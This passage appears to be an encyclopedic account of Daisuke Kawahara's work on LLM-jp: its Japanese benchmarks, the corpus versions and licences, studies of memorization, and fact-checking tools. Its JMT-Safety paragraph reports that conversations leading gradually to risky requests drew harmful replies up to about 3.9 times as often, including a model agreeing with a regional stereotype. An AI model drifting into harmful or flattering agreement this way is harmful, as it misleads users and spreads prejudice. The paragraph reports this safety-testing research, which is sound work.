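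People removed documents that were incoherent, described something real or contradicted known facts. One removed document gave the atomic number 79 to an invented metal called "Ortal". That number belongs to gold, so a model that had learned this might give the true answer and lose a point. Removing such documents makes the test depend less on what a model has already learned.

More than half of the questions only require the model to find a passage. The others need some reasoning, a calculation, or information from several places. For example, one document describes a drone that can carry 30 kg of rice, and the question is how many drones it takes to move 150 kg in one trip.

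The researchers tested nine models, including three from LLM-jp. GPT-4o did best overall and was especially far ahead on calculations, though two of the Chinese Qwen models did at least as well on product reviews. GPT-4o also graded the answers, including its own, which is a weakness of the test.

Even GPT-4o made some surprising mistakes. One document describes an invented country with a river along its eastern border. When asked which bank of the river the country is on, GPT-4o and the largest Qwen model both answered east, but the correct answer is west.

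The team also asked the models the questions without supplying the documents. The models got almost none right except by luck, mostly on questions with only two possible answers. The design therefore worked, but it may stop working if the documents go online and end up in training data. In March 2025, the team was still deciding how to release them. Li, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) presented the benchmark in *Construction of a Japanese RAG Benchmark Using Synthetic Documents on Non-existent Entities* at an international conference in May 2026.

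### Conversations, instructions and cars

In March 2026, Kawahara's group presented three more ways of testing models. For one of them, JMT-Safety, the group turned the single questions in AnswerCarefully, an earlier Japanese safety test, into conversations that gradually lead up to the risky request.

In one example, the user mentions a friend who thinks people from Kyoto look down on everyone else, and asks whether to correct him. Later the user asks the model to consider whether the friend might be right, and an LLM-jp model replies that he may have a point. According to Waseda University, models gave harmful replies up to about 3.9 times as often in conversations as in answers to single questions. A model that passes a test of single questions may therefore be much less safe in ordinary use.

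ProcedureFC checks the instructions a language model gives when a user asks how to do something. Programs for checking facts already existed, but the Waseda University researchers found none for this kind of answer. Instructions can be wrong even when every step is sensible, for example if the steps are in the wrong order. ProcedureFC breaks the answer into steps or a flowchart and then checks it. The group reports that this detects hallucinations accurately.

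Aoki and Kawahara asked whether LLMs simulate other minds. In another study, the group examined how models represent Japanese compound verbs, which join two verbs into one. Waseda University reports that the models store a compound as a single unit and do not simply add the meanings of its parts.

JaCarEval, the third of the March 2026 projects, tests whether in-car voice assistants give appropriate replies. It also tests how well the language models that grade those replies can tell good ones from bad. This second test matters for much of the group's recent work because the group increasingly uses models as judges.

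## What does he do in the LLM-jp project?

Kawahara leads LLM-jp's corpus construction group, which collects and cleans the text used to train the project's models. NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs* (2026), the April announcement of the LLM-jp-4 models, names him as the group's leader. The project's first technical report, *LLM-jp* (2024), credits him and Keisuke Sakaguchi with leading the group's work.

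### How LLM-jp began

In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Association for Natural Language Processing held an emergency panel on whether ChatGPT meant the end of the field. Kurohashi (2024) showed his slides from that panel in *LLM-jp*, a lecture on the project. His list of older tasks in question included splitting text into words, parsing, and filling in what a sentence leaves out, all of which he and Kawahara had worked on for years. He concluded that the old kind of NLP would end and a new kind would begin, and he urged his colleagues to build an open language model together.

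About 30 NLP researchers started a study group that May. A few large organisations controlled the strongest models and no longer published how they made them. Only 0.11% of GPT-3's dataset was Japanese, and the researchers worried that models trained mainly on English would overshadow Japanese culture if they became the world standard. They also thought it risky for Japan to rely entirely on foreign models.

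LLM-jp publishes its discussions and failures as well as its results. For example, it reported that a network fault forced the team to train its first model on 96 graphics processors instead of the planned 128. Anyone who agrees with the project's aims can join, and more than 2,600 people had joined by March 2026.

### Four versions of the corpus

Researchers measure training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. These are the sizes, in billions of tokens, that Kawahara gave in his slides from September 2024 and his slides from November 2025:

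| Version | Japanese | English | Other languages | Code | Total | Japanese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 (August 2023) | 137 | 181 | 0 | 148 | 466 | 29% |
| v2 (December 2023) | 286 | 181 | 0 | 148 | 615 | 47% |
| v3 (July 2024) | 589 | 950 | 1 | 114 | 1,654 | 36% |
| v4 (June 2025) | 700 | 17,700 | 850 | 200 | 19,500 | under 4% |

The amount of Japanese text has grown fivefold, but its share fell sharply in v4 because the group added far more English text, including FineWeb, a huge public collection of web pages.

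The team made the first version quickly so they could go through the whole process of building a model. Its Japanese text came mostly from mC4, an existing web collection. The team chose how much text to use by a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens for each parameter, a number that a model adjusts as it learns. For their model's 13 billion parameters, this gives 260 billion tokens, and they took 270 billion from the corpus.

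For v2, Kawahara, Kurita, Arseny Tolmachev and two others extracted the Japanese pages from 2013 to mid-2023 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For v3, the group added web pages and PDFs using addresses from Japan's National Diet Library. The v4 corpus added older web collections, news, patents, laws and the minutes of parliament.

These new sources made the Japanese part of v4 only 19% larger than v3's. Many of the pages were probably already in the corpus, since the group removed duplicates across all its Japanese text.

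Kawahara's goal is 3 trillion tokens of Japanese, more than four times what v4 contains. He said Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen were each trained on over 30 trillion tokens across all languages.

### Cleaning the text

Much of the web is unsuitable for training, so for v1 the group dropped pages with offensive words, pages from domains rarely used in Japan, and pages with no hiragana or katakana, the two scripts that distinguish Japanese from Chinese.

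The filters for v2 were more elaborate. They measured how much of a page was hiragana, how much was links, and how much the page shrank when compressed, which reveals repetitive text. They also used a small language model to find paragraphs that did not look like normal Japanese.

The group used Uzushio, a tool from the company Works Applications, to find duplicates. It gives each document a short fingerprint, designed to be similar for similar documents, so it can find near-copies without comparing every pair word by word. Copies had also been a problem in Kawahara's work on case frames.

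Kawahara's slides describe a trade-off in which stricter filters leave better text but less of it. The trade-off is harder for Japanese because there is less text to begin with.

The group also builds the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. A tokenizer trained on raw web pages can learn a stock phrase, such as a browser instruction, as a single token. To prevent this, the group first split the Japanese training text into words using older language-analysis tools, MeCab and the Juman dictionary.

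### Choosing what the model reads

For LLM-jp-4, the group compared mixtures of training text by training on 400 billion or 2 trillion tokens and then testing the resulting models. One trial used all the text once, and others repeated the high-quality text two or four times.

The mixture the group chose, the sixteenth after the baseline, repeats high-quality text eight times, general Japanese web pages four times and general English web pages up to four times. Chinese and Korean web pages appear once. The group used a score for how educational a page is to adjust the number of repeats.

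Repeating the Japanese text makes it a larger part of training than its 4% share of the corpus suggests. Kawahara gave the number of repeats for a training run of 20 trillion tokens. Four passes through 0.7 trillion tokens of Japanese would make 2.8 trillion, or 14% of such a run, and the extra repeats of high-quality Japanese would add to that.

The actual run was shorter than in Kawahara's plan, so the data was probably repeated fewer times. NII reported that LLM-jp-4 used about 10.5 trillion tokens for pre-training, drawn from the 19.5 trillion in the corpus. A second stage used another 1.2 trillion, including text written by language models, which brings the total to the "approximately 12 trillion" in NII's announcement.

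NII released two LLM-jp-4 models in April 2026. One has 8.6 billion parameters. The other has about 32 billion but uses only 3.8 billion at a time, which reduces the computation needed to run it. On a Japanese conversation test graded by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, they scored 7.54 and 7.82, against 7.29 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o was almost two years old by then, so the result does not show that LLM-jp matches the leading models of 2026.

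LLMC's *大規模言語モデル「LLM-jp-4.1」シリーズを公開* (28 September 2026) describes the next release, LLM-jp-4.1, as an improvement in post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to answer questions and follow instructions. The release did not depend on a new corpus. The new models are better at mathematics and science, can call other programs, and are less likely to answer questions that users didn't ask. LLMC is working on LLM-jp-4.2.

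### Rights and licences

Text that LLM-jp may use for training is not always text that it may publish. Kawahara's group sorts its sources into five classes:

| Class | Train a model on it | Show the text in search results | Give copies to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| L2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| L3 | Yes | No, only details such as the source | No |
| LX | No | – | – |
| LZ | LLM-jp does not use it at all | – | – |

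Much of the new Japanese text that Kawahara wants is in the middle of this table. In November 2025 he listed about 300,000 government publications from the National Diet Library, mostly from before 1996, as L3. He listed 3 million page images of classical Japanese books, with their text, from the National Institute of Japanese Literature as L2. By March 2026 the institute had begun working with LLMC to supply classical texts, according to Kameda, a researcher at the National Institutes for the Humanities.

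This creates a conflict between having more Japanese text and being fully open. If a future model is trained on L2 or L3 books, outsiders will not be able to download all of its training data. For LLM-jp-4, NII said it had chosen text that other people could obtain. Kurohashi had already acknowledged in 2024 that LLMC, unlike LLM-jp, might do some closed work, including on data.

At the 2024 symposium, people asked Kawahara whether the group could use academic books from before and after the war. In the written answers that LLMC published, he said it could, and was already working on out-of-copyright books in the library's digital collection. He also wanted a wider range of books and was considering working with publishers while respecting authors' rights.

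A language model's licence can also apply to text the model helped produce. The group wanted to use MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, a public collection of mathematical writing, but its makers had used Llama to select and rephrase the text. According to Kawahara's slides, using the collection would have required LLM-jp to pass on Llama's licence terms. The group therefore began to rebuild it with GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model whose licence does not require this.

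LLM-jp's resources are free of charge, but users still have to check the terms. The licence differs from one part of the corpus to another, as LLMC told participants in its 2025 symposium.

### What a model remembers

A model can reproduce parts of its training text word for word, which is a problem if the text is private or under copyright. Kiyomaru, Sugiura, Kawahara and Kurohashi studied this in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024). Kawahara's 2024 slides give the results for LLM-jp's first 13-billion-parameter model.

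The researchers gave the model the beginning of a passage from its training text and checked whether it continued with the original words. Kawahara's example is Article 9 of the Japanese constitution, in which Japan renounces war. The researchers counted a continuation as memorised if it scored at least 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences on which an exact copy scores 1.

They found that three factors affected whether the model reproduced a passage: how often the passage appeared in the training text, how much of it they gave the model, and how late in training it last appeared. The model hardly ever reproduced passages that had appeared fewer than ten times. It reproduced up to 60% of those that had appeared between 10 and 100 times when the prompt was long and the passages had appeared recently in training. It forgot even frequent passages after a while.

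This is another reason to remove duplicates. Under the plan to read the best text eight times, a passage that occurs once in the corpus would still be in the range that the first model rarely memorised, but one that occurs on several websites would not. These figures are for an early model, and the limits may be different for LLM-jp-4.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

Kawahara's group is also building tools that search the training text for the likely source of a model's answer. In one example about the old belief that catfish cause earthquakes, the search found a Wikipedia article and a page on a geology website. It also showed that the geology page was used near the start of training and the Wikipedia article about halfway through.

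In his 2024 slides, Kawahara gave three uses for this. It can help users decide whether to trust an answer, let LLM-jp credit an author whose work the answer resembles, and help researchers study hallucinations. He argued that it requires an open corpus. Outsiders cannot do it with GPT-4. They cannot do it with Llama 3 either, because Meta released the model but not its training text.

LLM-jp FactCheck, which Kawahara built with Kiyomaru and colleagues, also compares the answer with what it finds. If a model writes that Donald Trump is a Democratic president of the United States, the system splits this into two claims, that he is a Democrat and that he is president, and searches the corpus for each. It finds a text saying that he ran as a Republican, which contradicts the first claim, and one calling him the 45th and 47th president, which supports the second.

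The researchers tried it on ten correct and ten incorrect quiz answers from LLM-jp's 172-billion-parameter model. They found text supporting all ten correct answers and none of the incorrect ones, although the corpus contained the right information for eight of those. One incorrect answer was that prime time on Japanese television ends at about 10 p.m., although the model had been trained on a page giving the correct time of 11 p.m.

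This suggests that many hallucinations do not come from false statements in the training text. Twenty answers are too few to estimate how many, and the search matches words, so it can miss a source that makes the same claim in different words. One correct answer was less impressive than it seemed, because the corpus included the quiz question with its answer. Although the model and corpus are open, the system relies on GPT-4o, a closed model, to split the answers into claims and judge them.

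A more basic limit is that the system compares a claim with a text that may itself be wrong. If it finds a page saying that the earth is flat, it will mark that claim as supported. The text may also be out of date. *Constructing a Japanese Verdict Prediction Dataset for Fact-Checking of LLM-Generated Texts* (Masano, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage saying that Trump was a Democrat in 2005. This passage supports the same claim that the passage calling him a Republican refutes.

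To improve the system, Kawahara and his colleagues have made two sets of examples. For the first, people split 517 answers from an LLM-jp model into single claims. Masano, Keyaki and colleagues (2026) reported the results in March in *LLMの生成テキストの真偽検証のための日本語言説分解データセットの構築と評価*. On average, answers to quiz questions contained between five and six claims, and answers from ordinary chat contained 32. Language models given the same task tended to split the text too little. The team presented the work internationally in May, in *Constructing a Japanese Claim Decomposition Dataset for Fact-Checking of LLM-Generated Texts*.

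The second set, which the team presented in July 2026, has 28,147 pairs of a claim and a text. People labelled each pair by whether the text supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. They distinguished between what a text states and what a reader can reasonably infer from it, but often disagreed about which applied. With the best prompt, GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels about 70% of the time.

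Only 369 of the pairs (1.3%) are contradictions, so the set is much better for testing whether a system recognises support than whether it catches false statements, which is what a fact-checker most needs to do.

### Images

Okazaki leads LLM-jp's multimodal group and works with Kawahara and Kurita on models that handle images. In his abstract for the National Institute of Informatics, he wrote that nobody knew how well existing models understood Japanese scenery, customs and culture. According to the Institute of Science Tokyo, the Association gave the team behind LLM-jp-3 VILA a special committee award in March 2025, a year before the one for WAON. LLM-jp has since released a trial version of a successor, LLM-jp-4-VL, and lists both models in its *Release*.

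### Talks and public statements

Kawahara regularly reports on the corpus at LLM-jp's meetings (listed in LLM-jp's *Resources*) and has spoken about it at NII's annual symposium. His talks in 2024 and 2025 were about building a corpus for models strong in Japanese. LLMC (2026) lists his talk for the symposium on 5 November 2026 as "Corpus Construction for Open Japanese Large Language Models".

In his 2024 and 2025 slides, Kawahara briefly discusses risks related to training text. He asks whether a model's output might closely resemble a copyrighted work, and lists filters for harmful documents and sensitive personal information among the group's tasks. He does not discuss regulation in either set of slides.

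In a written answer from 2024, Kawahara said that LLM-jp did nothing explicit to help its models deal with differences between languages in translation, such as the Japanese habit of leaving out the subject. He had spent years writing programs to find those missing subjects. He thought that the models learned to handle these differences from translated texts in their training data, and that adding more of those texts was one way to improve the models.
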